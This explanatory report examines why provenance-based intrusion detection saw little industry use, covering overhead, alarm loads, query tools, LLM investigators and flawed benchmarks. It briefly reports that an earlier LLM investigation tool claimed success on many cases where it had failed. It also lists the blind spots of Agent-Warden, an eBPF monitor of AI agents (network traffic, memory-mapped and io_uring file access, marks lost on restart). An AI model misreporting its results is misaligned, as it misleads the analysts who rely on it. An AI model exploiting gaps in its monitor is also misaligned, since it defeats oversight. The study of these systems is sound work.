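Dong and colleagues tested their detection systems on several data sets whose sizes show how far complete capture can be from that range. Three are public recordings of staged attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Another came from a security company's EDR product running on the servers and staff computers of ten customers.

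| Data set | Machines | Days | Total size | Per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA-Trace | 1 | 11 | 62 GB | 5.6 GB |
| DARPA-Cadets | 1 | 11 | 14 GB | 1.3 GB |
| DARPA-Theia | 1 | 11 | 7.5 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Production EDR | 300 or more | 5 | 16.85 GB | at most 11 MB |

The machine in DARPA-Trace produced about 500 times as much data per day as the average machine in the production set. Events are roughly 1 KB in both, but DARPA-Trace contains about 6.5 million a day, compared with at most 11,300 for each production machine, or one every seven or eight seconds. The EDR product probably recorded fewer kinds of event or discarded many before sending them. The customers' machines may also have been less busy than the DARPA machine, and the totals are not enough to separate these causes.

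A company that keeps records from 1,200 machines for 90 days would need about 1.2 TB of storage at the production rate. The managers' upper limit of 100 MB per machine per day would allow 10.8 TB. At the DARPA-Trace rate, the company would need about 609 TB and would have to move nearly 7 TB across its network every day.

UNICORN, a detection system that uses CamFlow as its collector, reportedly needed even more storage than DARPA-Trace, at about 25 GB per machine per day in the survey of papers. Other systems needed only a few hundred megabytes.

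Managers may have called storage optional, despite its high cost at these rates, because they were thinking of the products they knew, whose output already fitted within their limits. The production set, at 11 MB, is below the lowest limit any of them named. They might have ranked storage higher if they had been offered a system that produced 5.6 GB a day.

### Memory on the server

Managers were much firmer about limiting server memory use, which all ten treated as a requirement. A manager at the vendor Sangfor described trying provenance-based detection for a customer with 1,200 machines. The software needed 800 MB for each machine's graph, and the test server ran out of memory after 40 machines.

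Forty machines at 800 MB each need 32 GB, presumably about what the server had. All 1,200 would have needed 960 GB, or 30 such servers. The same manager gave a limit of 26 MB per machine, or 31 GB for all 1,200. That limit seems to be the most each machine could use if one ordinary server were to handle the whole customer.

The three detection systems that Dong and colleagues tested also exceeded the 20 MB threshold. On the production data, HOLMES needed 84 MB of memory per machine, UNICORN 219 MB and ProvDetector 240 MB. On DARPA-Trace, HOLMES needed 9.6 GB for a single machine and ProvDetector ran out of memory. HOLMES and ProvDetector keep the whole graph in memory, so they need more as the record grows. UNICORN keeps only a sliding window of recent events, and its memory use stayed between 213 and 274 MB on every data set.

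The cost of server memory comes from detecting attacks as they happen. An organisation that only wanted to investigate attacks afterwards could write the record to disk and load the relevant part when needed. Memory cost therefore helps explain why companies did not buy provenance-based detection, but it is a weaker reason for not capturing provenance at all.

Dong and colleagues suggest that detection systems could move older events to disk and fetch them during an investigation. They also suggest filtering events on the monitored machines so that only suspicious activity reaches the server. This filtering would save server memory but add to the load on the monitored machines, and managers most wanted to keep that load down.

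### Compression

Compression is the way to reduce storage that sacrifices the least. Colleagues of the CamFlow team stored a provenance graph in 8% of the space it took in PROV-JSON, the standard text format. PROV-JSON is wordy, so other formats may not shrink as much. If the DARPA data did shrink to 8%, DARPA-Theia would fall within the managers' range at about 55 MB a day, and DARPA-Cadets would be on its edge at about 102 MB. DARPA-Trace would still exceed it at about 450 MB.

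Compression does not reduce the slowdown, because the collector has to record each event before it can be compressed. It also leaves the graph with the same number of nodes and edges, and Pasquier and colleagues note that queries take longer as the graph grows. Compression itself also uses resources. NodeMerge, one of the methods for shrinking provenance data, uses about 929 MB of memory, more than nine times the questionnaire's limit for a monitored machine. It would have to run on the server, after all the data had crossed the network.

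### Selective capture

Recording fewer events saves storage, but someone has to decide in advance which events will matter. In 2014, Bates and colleagues built Provenance Walls, a module for LPM that used the labels SELinux already attaches to programs and files. It recorded an event only if one of the objects involved had a label on the administrator's list. This cut storage by up to 74% compared with their version of Hi-Fi.

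Skipping events under Provenance Walls did not save time. Building the Linux kernel took 2.2% longer under Hi-Fi, which recorded everything it could, and 2.8% longer under Provenance Walls when it was set not to record the build. Before ignoring an event, Provenance Walls had to compare the event's labels with a list of 2,015 entries, which could take longer than writing the record. The prototype also crashed the kernel during one set of tests.

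CamFlow also has a fixed overhead, though a lower one. With only selective capture enabled, the Postmark benchmark still took 6% longer because CamFlow has to attach its data to each new object and check whether to record it. The reduction in data depends on what the user leaves out. In a test that fetched a single web page, leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the data by only 20%, but Pasquier and colleagues expected a reduction of several orders of magnitude for someone interested in a few applications or one user.

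It is best to discard unwanted events before the collector runs. Linux 6.0 and later can attach an eBPF program to a single container, an isolated group of processes, so that activity elsewhere on the machine does not trigger the program. Houssel and colleagues compared this with two other methods on a machine running two identical containers, only one of which needed recording. In the test that started new processes, the overhead was 0.45% when the program was attached to one container, 0.85% when it ran for both and checked which one each event came from, and 1.66% when it recorded both and left the sorting until later. For file creation, even the method with the lowest overhead added 7.89%.

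Selective capture omits part of the history, and how much that matters depends on the question. Suppose an administrator sets CamFlow to track a payroll file and everything that later receives data from it. If a malicious script reads the file and sends the contents elsewhere, the record will include where they went. It won't include how the script arrived, because the script was downloaded before it read the file. Pasquier and colleagues therefore say that this kind of tracking suits questions about where data has gone, but not necessarily questions about where it came from. Answering the second kind requires the collector to have recorded events before anyone had a reason to care about them.

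The overhead of one recent selective collector is close to the managers' threshold. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF tool that tracks an AI agent, a language model that acts on a computer by running commands. The tool marks the agent's process, any process the agent starts, any file they write and any process that later reads such a file. In a synthetic test that started programs and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times, it added between 0.2% and 1.1% to the running time on a 16-core desktop processor and 3.5% on an eight-core ARM machine, slightly more than the questionnaire's 3%.

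The tool keeps its overhead low partly by covering little. It records nothing about network connections, and it misses files that a program accesses by mapping them into memory or through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. The marks on files also disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards the structures that hold them. After a restart, the tool would no longer connect an intruder's file to the process that wrote it, even if the file was still on the disk.

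## Output that analysts could not use

A company that could afford continuous capture would still need people to interpret the record. *LLM-driven Provenance Forensics for Threat Investigation and Detection* (Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes analysts writing one-off queries, matching up scattered evidence and reconstructing attacks piece by piece. On this explanation, the labour kept provenance out of daily use more than the cost of machines did. Detection systems gave analysts too many alarms or too much graph to read, searches were slow, and the query tools required unusual skills.

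### What an analyst does with a graph

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, give an example from the security centre of a large internet company. An alarm went off because `Python.exe`, which runs Python scripts, had contacted a malicious address. To find out how the attack began, an analyst has to do four things:

1. Choose a starting event, which here is the contact with the malicious address.
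2. Trace backwards. Python was running a script that had started out as a file ending in `.md`, normally a text document. That file came from an archive called `Revit.zip`, which a download program had fetched.
3. Prune the trace. It also leads to `Explorer.exe`, the Windows desktop and file manager, which is connected to so much ordinary activity that following it further would tell the analyst very little.
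4. Interpret what is left. The trace leads to several internet addresses, and the analyst has to work out which one supplied the archive.

The attack an analyst is looking for is usually a short sequence of events in a much larger graph. Li and colleagues examined 596 alarms by hand and found that most attacks had between three and ten steps. *ProGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that traces often produce more than a million edges, largely because of dependency explosion. Most of the work is therefore pruning the graph.

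### Too many alarms or too much to read

Dong and colleagues measured this workload on their production data and drew limits of 0.1 alarms per machine per day and 50 nodes per graph from their questionnaire. The table compares these limits with the output of the three detection systems and scales the results to a company with 300 machines.

| System | Alarms per machine per day | Alarms per day, 300 machines | Nodes per alarm | Nodes to read per day |
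|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | 12.1 | 3,630 | 81 | 294,030 |
| ProvDetector | 56.3 | 16,890 | 5 | 84,450 |
| UNICORN | 0.13 | 39 | 17,853 | 696,267 |
| Questionnaire limit | 0.1 | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |

Li and colleagues found that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alarm. At that rate, the questionnaire's limit of 30 alarms would take 5 to 10 hours, or about one person's working day. The 3,630 alarms from HOLMES would take at least 605 hours, or a day's work for 76 people. ProvDetector's graphs are small enough to check quickly, but even at one minute each they would occupy 35 people.

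UNICORN comes close to the limit on alarms, but its graphs are hundreds of times too large. It condenses a machine's whole graph into a list of numbers and compares this with the machine's normal behaviour. If they differ too much, it raises one alarm for the entire graph and can't identify the part that caused it. HOLMES and ProvDetector examine individual chains of events, so they can show the analyst a small piece of the graph, but they make many more decisions that could be wrong.

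If a machine produces 10,000 chains of events a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 200, the detector will raise 50 false alarms a day. A detector with the same error rate that gives one verdict a day on the whole machine will raise a false alarm about once every 200 days, but the analyst will have to search the whole day's activity to investigate it.

Filtering alarms helps, but it still leaves too many. Dong and colleagues estimate that NoDoze, which ranks alarms by how unusual their underlying events are, would cut HOLMES's alarms by about 84%. That would leave 1.94 per machine per day, or 582 a day for 300 machines. Later detectors have similar trouble. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) describes most leading systems as producing alerts with tens of thousands of nodes or events. It attributes this to researchers designing detectors to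 score well on particular accuracy measures rather than to be useful to security teams.

A company might get fewer alarms than Dong and colleagues did, because it could adjust the detection rules to its own machines. Goyal and Bates report in *Lessons Learned through Customer Discovery in a Provenance-based Security Start-Up* (2026) that organisations routinely switch off rules that raise too many false alarms. Many of the people they interviewed handled only five to ten alarms a week. But a company that switches off a rule may miss the attacks that rule was meant to catch, and catching more attacks was a large part of the case for provenance.

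The managers' rankings do not support the claim that labour mattered more than machine overhead. Eight of the ten named the number of alarms as a factor, but only two ranked it above the slowdown of monitored machines. The other six put it second. Only four managers mentioned graph size, and all ranked it fourth. They were the four whose companies already used or sold provenance-based detection, so people may notice this problem only once they have such a system.

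### Why searches slow down

To trace backwards, software looks up every earlier event that could have affected the starting node and adds the sources of those events to a queue. It then does the same for each node in the queue until none are left. The time this takes depends on how many events the trace reaches. Each file or process has more ancestors the longer the machine has been recording, and each false link adds more.

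Search time was a serious problem for an early use of LPM, which aimed to stop confidential data leaving a machine. Each time a program tried to send something over the network, the system searched the data's history for confidential sources. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) reports that a search took 21 milliseconds or more even on a fairly small graph held in memory, and that the time grew in proportion to the graph's size. At that rate, a graph 100 times larger would delay every transmission by at least two seconds.

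Searches across many machines took much longer, which could give an intruder time to do a great deal of damage. Pasquier and colleagues cite early attempts to use provenance in production, in which forensic queries at an organisation with about 150 workstations could take hours or days.

CamQuery avoids searching the history by doing the work as events happen. To track confidential data, it labels the original file and copies the label to every process or file that later receives data from it. When a program tries to send something, CamQuery only has to check for the label, which takes the same time however long the history is. This works well for rules written in advance, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what led to an unexpected alarm.

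ProGQL, a system by Shao and colleagues, speeds up searches of stored history. It keeps events in an indexed database and fetches only those the trace needs, whereas earlier tools often loaded everything into more than 100 GB of memory. In tests on 14 attacks, with an average of 19 million events to search for each, searches finished within 224 seconds and used about 5 GB of memory on average.

These results suggest that the delays of hours or days came partly from poor software and could be avoided even with a long history. Still, ProGQL could load new events from only 50 to 100 machines at a time with ordinary hard disks. Solid-state disks raised the loading rate from 3,000 to 8,000 events per second, which should be enough for a few hundred machines at most.

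### What it took to write a query

An organisation that stored its provenance in a general graph database could use that database's query language. One of the best known is Cypher, the language of the Neo4j database. Finding the processes that wrote a particular file takes one line:

`MATCH (p:Process)-[:WROTE]->(f:File {name: "/tmp/report.pdf"}) RETURN p`

The query describes a process connected to a file by a "wrote" edge, and the database returns every match. To write it, an analyst has to know the syntax and the names this database uses for processes, files and events. These names vary from one collector to another.

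A backward trace is harder to express. It should include an event only if that event began before a later one on the same path ended, since otherwise it could not have influenced the later event. The query therefore has to compare each new edge with those it has already found. Shao and colleagues argue that Cypher has no adequate way to do this. They needed 32 Cypher queries to get the same result as one query in ProGQL, a Cypher-based language they designed for the purpose.

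ProGQL queries can still be complicated. One example investigates an attack in which an intruder stole passwords from one machine and packed them into an archive on another. The query does the following:

- It traces back from the archive and gives each event a weight based on its timing, the amount of data involved and the number of connections around it.
- It uses the weights to score the places where the attack might have started, and keeps the 15 highest.
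- It traces forward from those 15 and keeps only the events that appear in both traces.
- It repeats the process for the other machine and combines the two results.

The full query is more than 20 lines long. Whoever wrote it had to supply the archive's name, the machines' network addresses, the number of a specific event, two cut-off times written as 19-digit numbers and a formula for the weights. An analyst would know some of these only after considerable investigation.

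ProGQL queries contained on average 15 times fewer words than the Cypher equivalents and ran in 21 seconds compared with 478. That is a clear improvement for someone who already knows how to write ProGQL queries, but a word count doesn't measure how many security analysts could choose a sensible weighting formula or notice that a poor one had removed the evidence they needed.

Using CamQuery required programming in C. Its sample program for catching confidential data is only 39 lines long, but an analyst writing such a program has to decide which of more than three dozen kinds of event should pass on the confidential label. Leaving out the wrong one would let data escape without a warning. The program can also run inside the kernel, and few companies would want a security analyst who is new to C writing code that runs there.

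### Whether analysts could read the graphs

All ten managers in the study by Dong and colleagues found graphs easier to interpret than isolated alarms. Those from ByteDance and Tencent Security said a novice could learn to read most graphs with 7 to 14 days of training. If so, the graphs themselves were not much of an obstacle.

Goyal and Bates found much less enthusiasm. Adam Bates had led the work on LPM, and the two founded a company, Provenance Security, to sell this kind of analysis. They conducted hundreds of interviews with security staff and executives and showed some interviewees a demonstration system. It contained several weeks of simulated activity, including an attack that spread across several machines, and displayed related alarms together on a graph.

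Many security engineers found the graphs too complex. They expected time to run from left to right, but a graph laid out strictly that way became so wide that they had to keep scrolling. Versioning made this worse by filling the screen with copies of the same object. A head of investigations at a university said junior analysts lacked the experience to interpret such low-level events. Several people wanted to see only the main steps of the attack.

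Analysts also wanted to work with tables, which they already knew how to search, filter and combine. One said that querying logs in a table was faster than examining a graph. This suggests that a provenance system might attract more users if it presented results as tables and hid the graph.

The two accounts may differ mainly because the graphs did. Dong and colleagues report that the managers found even low-level graphs easy to read if they were concise, and ByteDance's system produced a deliberately limited graph around each alarm. Goyal and Bates showed people a graph with nearly all the detail left in. The comparisons also differed, and a small graph can be clearer than an isolated alarm but slower to use than a familiar table. Both accounts rest on opinions and reactions rather than timed tests of whether analysts reached the right answer, and Goyal and Bates call their findings anecdotal.

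Their interviews also suggest that analysts may seldom have wanted to trace an attack all the way back, which is a more basic reason to doubt this explanation. Most followed a playbook, a fixed list of checks for each type of alarm, and many had contracts that limited how long they could spend. The longest delays often came from waiting for a device's owner to reply, which a faster or clearer graph would not have shortened.

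### Language models as investigators

Since 2025, researchers have tried using large language models to do much of the analyst's work. A model can read a file name or command and make a reasonable guess at its purpose, which older pruning methods based on timing and frequency could not do. It can also write queries and explain the results in plain language.

However, a language model can't read the whole graph at once. *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical graph for one machine as covering several days and hundreds of thousands of events. Its system gives the model one small neighbourhood at a time, rewritten as a chronological list of events. *OCR-APT* (2025) has a model summarise suspicious parts of the graph as a report, then choose a file, process or address from the report to look up next.

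*The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on ten simulated attacks and compared it with two older methods, NoDoze and DepImpact. The table gives simple averages of the results. Recall is the share of the attack's events that the system found, and precision is the share of the events it kept that belonged to the attack.

| System | Events kept | Recall | Precision |
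|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 136 | 69% | 14% |
| DepImpact | 71 | 66% | 27% |
| TrackAgent (language model) | 42 | 84% | 54% |

An analyst could read 42 events in a few minutes, but nearly half would be irrelevant and about a sixth of the attack would be missing. In the worst case, the model misidentified the stage of the attack it had reached, so it stopped too early and found only 63% of the events. Four of the ten attacks come from a well-known public data set, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included information about those attacks, which would inflate its results.

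The best evidence from real work comes from Li and colleagues. Their system, SherAgent, has investigated 53,849 alarms at the internet company. Its language model fills in prepared queries, discards irrelevant results and selects up to three leads to follow. If a search finds nothing, the model widens it, for example by dropping the ending from a file name.

SherAgent solved the Python script case this way. The log had no record of Python opening the script, so a conventional trace stopped at `Explorer.exe`. The model found the script's name in the command that had started Python and searched for that name directly.

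Li and colleagues compared SherAgent with three academic systems and the company's earlier language-model tool. They used 175 solvable cases, in which the task was to find where the attack entered, and 25 that could not be solved from the logs. They ran the last two systems in the table three times each, so their results are given as ranges.

| System | Solved, complete logs (of 50) | Solved, gaps in logs (of 125) | False claims of success (of 25) |
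|---|---|---|---|
| DepImpact | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| ATLAS | 22 | 9 | 25 |
| OCR-APT | 13 | 26 | 25 |
| Company's earlier tool | 37–41 | 65–74 | 17–22 |
| SherAgent | 48–50 | 110–113 | 2–3 |

The cases were harder than the company's usual work. Gaps in the logs affect 11.4% of its investigations but 71% of the solvable cases here. The team also picked the 25 unsolvable cases because the earlier tool had wrongly claimed to solve them. In daily use, people checked 980 of SherAgent's investigations and judged more than 96% successful. Three of the eight authors work at Tencent Security, and the team was assessing its own system, so an independent test would be valuable.

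The earlier tool reported a high success rate, but people who checked its investigations found that only 64.7% had succeeded. Many of its reports were plausible but wrong. Some of the analysts Goyal and Bates interviewed distrusted language models for this reason. An analyst who has to check every report from the beginning saves little time.

SherAgent could greatly reduce labour costs if its accuracy holds up elsewhere. Each investigation takes under four minutes and costs less than $0.10, and ten practitioners who tried the system saved roughly 10 to 20 minutes per case. Investigating HOLMES's 3,630 daily alarms would cost less than $363 a day, compared with the wages of at least 76 analysts. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) also reports the dollar cost of investigating a full day of activity. However, Li and colleagues measured how often SherAgent found the source of an attack,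 which is a different task from recognising that thousands of alarms are false.

These tools came too late to affect the adoption of PASS, LPM or the early versions of CamFlow. They may also make a complete record less necessary, since much of SherAgent's advantage came from working around gaps. When the logs were complete, DepImpact found the entry point in all 50 cases without a language model. But it also returned wrong entry points in at least 41 of them, so an analyst would still have had to work out which was right.

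## Benefits that were not shown in real conditions

Faster searches and clearer reports are worthwhile only if the record behind them contains something an organisation needs to know. In 2018, *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* argued that a whole-system record would reveal intrusions. Intruders evade detectors by using methods they don't cover, but a history of the whole system should show the effects of an attack whatever the method. Papers on later detectors based on this idea reported near-perfect accuracy, but *ORTHRUS* (2025) describes industry as still reluctant to adopt them.

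Operators may have had good reason to hesitate. Most of the reported accuracy was measured on staged attacks, and the uses that researchers proposed outside security rarely got past the prototype stage.

### The DARPA recordings

To test a detector, researchers need a recording of an attack and the ordinary activity around it, and they need to know which events belonged to the attack. Companies rarely publish such recordings, which could reveal a lot about their machines and staff. DARPA's Transparent Computing programme provided them. It paid research teams to build provenance collectors, then held exercises in which one group attacked machines while the collectors recorded them. Data from the third exercise (E3) came out in 2018, and data from the fifth (E5) and a related set called OpTC followed in 2020. These three datasets became the field's standard tests.

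Most recent detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tristan Bilot and Thomas Pasquier, who led the work on CamFlow, give two reasons to distrust these detectors' high scores.

One problem is that researchers labelled far too much of the data as malicious. Some studies included every node within two steps of the attack, while others included everything descended from the attacker's starting point, or every event in the same batch. These methods marked thousands of nodes as malicious, but when Bilot, Pasquier and their colleagues checked the recordings by hand, they found between 41 and 123, depending on the data set.

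If 50 nodes belong to an attack but the labels mark 5,000 as malicious, a detector that flags all 5,000 has 100% precision according to the labels, even though 99% of the flagged nodes are harmless.

The other reason is that the recordings were too easy, because much of the background activity was synthetic and the attacks were conspicuous. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2026) compared the E3 data with data from a real company machine by calculating how much of each process's activity was new. In E3, over 96% of processes had less than 20% new activity. On the real machine only about 65% did, and for about a fifth of processes all the activity was new. A detector that treats new activity as suspicious will therefore do much better on the E3 data than on the real machine.

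Most security managers probably didn't check the labels, but they could see that a near-perfect score on a staged attack was weak evidence of how a product would behave on their own machines.

### Eight detectors in one framework

Research teams also prepared and divided the data in different ways, so their scores were hard to compare. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), Bilot, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt eight leading detectors in a single framework, identified nine shortcomings, and found that the detectors were not viable for practical deployment.

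Four of these problems made published results unreliable. Some detectors had learned from the test data. Researchers tuned their own system but not the ones they compared it with. Running the same detector twice with the same settings could give very different results, and papers did not measure this variation. The usual metrics did not measure whether a detector had found each attack. If one attack involves 100 nodes and another involves three, a detector that finds only the first attack has caught 97% of the malicious nodes but missed half the attacks.

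The other five would affect an operator directly: alerts that covered thousands of nodes, alarm thresholds that someone had to set by hand, needlessly complex models, poor scaling to many machines, and no practical way to detect attacks as they happened.

To measure detection more usefully, the team devised a score called attack detection precision. It tracks how many attacks a detector has found, and what share of the flagged nodes are malicious, as the alarm threshold falls. A score of 1 means the detector finds every attack without a false alarm, while a score near 0 means it finds them only after flagging many harmless nodes. On an E3 recording with three attacks, only Orthrus and Velox, both of which the team had built, came close to 1 when judged on individual nodes.

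Velox is by far the simpler of the two. For each event, it converts the names of the two objects involved, such as a command line and a file path, into numbers. A small neural network then predicts which type of system call connects the objects. The network is trained on normal activity, so its predictions tend to be poor for unusual combinations, and Velox flags the objects involved. It matched or beat the best existing detectors on five of seven DARPA data sets and used less time and memory.

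This result weakens the case for whole-system provenance, because Velox scores one event at a time and doesn't use the chains of cause and effect that make a provenance graph different from a list of events. An analyst may still need those chains to explain an alarm, but Velox could apparently raise the alarm without them. Bilot and Pasquier did not expect names alone to work so well, and they suggest that the DARPA attacks may be unrealistically easy to spot. If so, the data can't show how much a complete graph would help against more careful intruders.

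The new score favours the kind of precise detection that the team designed Orthrus and Velox to provide, so another group might have ranked the detectors differently. But Pasquier and Bilot call today's detectors "nowhere near ready for real-world use", and Pasquier, who has spent years building provenance systems, has little reason to disparage them.

### Tests on company data

Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on data from two security services at a large technology company, covering about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. They first asked whether a detector trained on one machine would work on another, because training and maintaining a separate model for every machine would be expensive.

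The table shows ranking accuracy, measured as AUC and averaged over the five detectors. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious node as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A sandbox is an isolated test machine on which the team staged one attack.

| Training data | Test data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
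| Windows sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.87 |
| A real user's Windows machine | Windows sandbox | 0.60 |
| Linux sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.49 |
| Linux sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.51 |
| Windows sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.64 |

Xiao and colleagues report falls of 26.77 percentage points for a different machine and 38.03 for a different platform, both from the 0.87 in the first row. The real user had downloaded files and made network connections, as the attacker later did, so the attack stood out less.

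The 38-point fall applies only to detectors trained on Linux and run on Windows. The average rose in the other direction, perhaps because the Windows data was more varied. The score of 0.51 for detectors trained and run on the same Linux machine is more worrying, because it is barely better than guessing. But the tests used only one attack on each platform, so these averages are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform in general.

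The team also tested the detectors on two real attacks. In one, intruders broke into more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, an intruder had been stealing information since before the company started recording, so the "normal" activity that the detectors learned from included the attack. Four of the five detectors had an AUC below 0.65 on both.

The exception was Nodlink, which looks for processes with unusual command lines and file names. It scored 0.92 on the mining attack and 0.94 on the theft. But it wrongly flagged nearly 40,000 processes in one day's data from one machine hit by the mining attack. Many were repeated runs of the same programs, and grouping them would have left 321 false alarms, still far too many for one machine.

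False alarms were also common when there was no attack. On a machine whose activity changed every day, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of what they examined. The activity included new behavior, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting, and familiar but rare behavior, such as over 2,000 scripts that collected hardware information.

Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10% by grouping similar processes and treating any large group as harmless. This could be risky, because the mining attack also ran the same programs many times.

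These results come from one company, which can't share the data. Xiao and colleagues also left every detector on its default settings, which a company would probably adjust. A more important limitation is that they found the attacks by investigating alarms from a rule-based detector, so the test could not include the attacks that would best justify buying a provenance-based detector, those that only it would have caught.

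### Missing and false links

The graphs in the DARPA recordings also contain errors. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar (2026) examined the E5 data from the TRACE collector, which they consider the most complete of the DARPA recordings.

| Error | Extent | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified files | 158,850 | Recording began after a program had opened the file |
| Unidentified processes | 11,600 | Recording began after the process had started |
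| Files with no recorded use | 2.85 million, 90% of them pipes | The collector lost track when programs renumbered their open files |
| False links through terminals and similar devices | About 4 billion paths | A device's input and output had the same name |
| Events in the wrong order | Not counted | Processor cores have slightly different clocks |

A pipe passes data from one process to another. A thief might use one to pass a packed copy of the payroll files to a program that sends it over the network. When the collector gives the two ends of the pipe different names, a backward trace from the network connection stops at that program and doesn't reach the payroll files.

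Terminals cause the opposite error. Suppose Alice's program prints a message on a terminal, and Bob later logs in and types a command on the same one. Because the record uses the same name for the terminal in both sessions, the graph contains a false data path from Alice's program to Bob's. Four billion such paths are a small share of the trillions in the graph, but they can appear in many traces because nearly every process uses a terminal.

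Kimm and colleagues built Improv, an extension of the eBPF-based collector eAudit, to prevent these errors. When a record lacks a name, Improv looks up the name in the running kernel. It also gives each file or pipe an identifier that stays the same when a program renumbers it, uses separate names for a terminal's input and output, and numbers all events from a single counter.

In tests with three ordinary programs, eAudit failed to identify 182 of 290 processes and put 2.2 million of 62.7 million events in the wrong order. Improv identified every process, put every event in the right order, and failed to identify only five of about 381,000 files and other objects. The programs ran 17.4% slower under Improv than with no collector, compared with 16.6% slower under eAudit. The repair therefore added little overhead, but the total is well above the 3% that security managers wanted.

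Improv can't repair the DARPA recordings because the machines' live state no longer exists. Kimm and colleagues also did not test whether the better graph helped anyone detect or investigate an attack. It might have, in which case earlier tests understated the value of provenance as well as overstating the detectors' accuracy.

### Reproducible science

Scientists often need to know which data, settings and software produced a result, and whole-system provenance can record much of this without their help. The likely buyers are computing centres, which would pay for the collection while scientists got most of the benefit.

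*Provenance Auditing in the GWDG* (Barnstorf, 2025) compared 30 provenance tools for a computing centre in Göttingen. It relied on published overhead figures, which came from different workloads, and it represents a student's view rather than the centre's policy. Barnstorf put the overhead of SPADE and CamFlow at roughly 10% to 20% and thought even 10% was very hard to justify, however useful the record might be. On a cluster of 1,000 machines, a 10% increase in running time uses up the capacity of about 91 of them.

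Barnstorf preferred two tools that record much less. Dataprov works with Snakemake, a program in which scientists list each step of an analysis with its input and output files. Dataprov records those files, the software versions and the user, with almost no slowdown. Barnstorf points out that saving a copy of the Snakemake file at each run would do much of the same. ProvBook saves the code and output from each run of a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and lets the user scroll back through earlier versions.

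These tools describe the work in terms that scientists already use. Whole-system capture also records events outside the workflow, such as someone editing an input file by hand, but it adds links like the one between `sort` and `mount` that distracted PASS users. For someone who mainly wants to rerun an analysis, the workflow's own record may be enough.

Barnstorf also recommended studying LPS, an unreleased collector for scientific clusters that reportedly kept its overhead to 1%. LPS does this partly by recording less when a program reads and writes heavily, so a low-overhead collector seems possible if users can accept gaps in the record.

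According to Barnstorf, scientists often understand the benefits of provenance only in hindsight, so a tool that takes effort to use will attract few of them. A scientist who can't reproduce a figure from two years ago would want the record now, but it exists only if the centre had the collector switched on at the time. Barnstorf gives no evidence of how common this is. If it is common, low demand doesn't prove that the record has little value, and a short trial won't show its value.

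### Compliance and data-loss prevention

In *From Here to Provtopia*, Pasquier, Eyers and Seltzer imagine a world where people can see where their personal data has gone and stop it going further. They propose using whole-system provenance to check compliance with laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Companies that handle personal data would be the natural buyers, since they can face large fines for breaking these laws.

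The demonstrations were modest. Pasquier and colleagues cite a project that used comic strips to show people how data from their fitness trackers had been used, and call it "not yet widely deployable". They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had built some of the other applications they describe. Many of the applications that did exist used purpose-built collectors, which suggests that developers could often get the information they needed without recording the whole system.

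A regulator may want to know whose data a company used, why, and whether that person agreed. If a database holds the records of a million customers, the kernel can record that the database program read a file and sent data over the network, but not which customer's details it sent or why. The database can log the customer, and the application that made the request can log the purpose.

Pasquier and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding records from applications to the system-wide graph. The combined graph would also show connections that no single application records, such as two programs using the same file. But this requires modifying applications, which whole-system capture was meant to avoid. Once a company has changed its applications to record whose data they handle, those records may be enough to answer most of a regulator's questions. Meta's lineage system tracks tables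 and nothing below them, which suggests that a large company can find this level of detail sufficient.

Data-loss prevention is a stronger reason for system-wide capture, because someone stealing data won't use only the applications that keep good records. LPM and CamQuery showed that a system could follow confidential data and block its release. However, dependency explosion would spread the label from one confidential attachment to every message the mail program sent afterwards, and blocking them all would stop ordinary email too. A prototype can show that labels spread correctly without showing how often blocking would interrupt legitimate work.

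Pasquier and colleagues thought that capture was already efficient enough and that "the only missing piece is a compelling application". Operators would dispute the claim about efficiency. Goyal and Bates wrote in 2026 that the field still had to demonstrate the business potential of provenance.

### Two meanings of accuracy

Dong and colleagues' interviews with managers cast doubt on this explanation. The managers already believed that provenance-based detection worked better, and accuracy hardly affected their decisions, so a lack of proof can't be what deterred them.

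Managers and academic critics disagree about how accurate detectors are partly because they measure accuracy differently. Managers consider a detector accurate if it catches enough test attacks, and they count false alarms separately as an operating cost. Critics usually count how many nodes the detector classifies or ranks correctly, so false alarms lower its accuracy. If a detector catches nine out of ten attacks but 99% of the nodes it flags are harmless, both groups would reject it because of the false alarms. A manager may call it accurate but too expensive to run, while a critic would call it inaccurate.

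The two measures can also lead to opposite judgements. In the Windows sandbox test by Xiao and colleagues, Orthrus flagged only one of 44 malicious nodes, along with about three harmless ones. That is a very low detection rate for nodes, but a manager would see an attack caught with about three false alarms. On the mining attack, Orthrus had an AUC of only 0.64, yet on average it flagged nine malicious nodes and nine harmless ones, few enough for an analyst to check in a morning. In another count in the same paper, it flagged six nodes, all harmless, so a company could not rely on the better result.

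Some of the disagreement remains even when both sides count attacks. Orthrus flagged none of the 16 malicious nodes in the information theft, so by a manager's standard it missed the attack. The managers based their confidence on test attacks, which may have been as easy to detect as DARPA's. They were also interviewed before Orthrus existed and may have had other products in mind.

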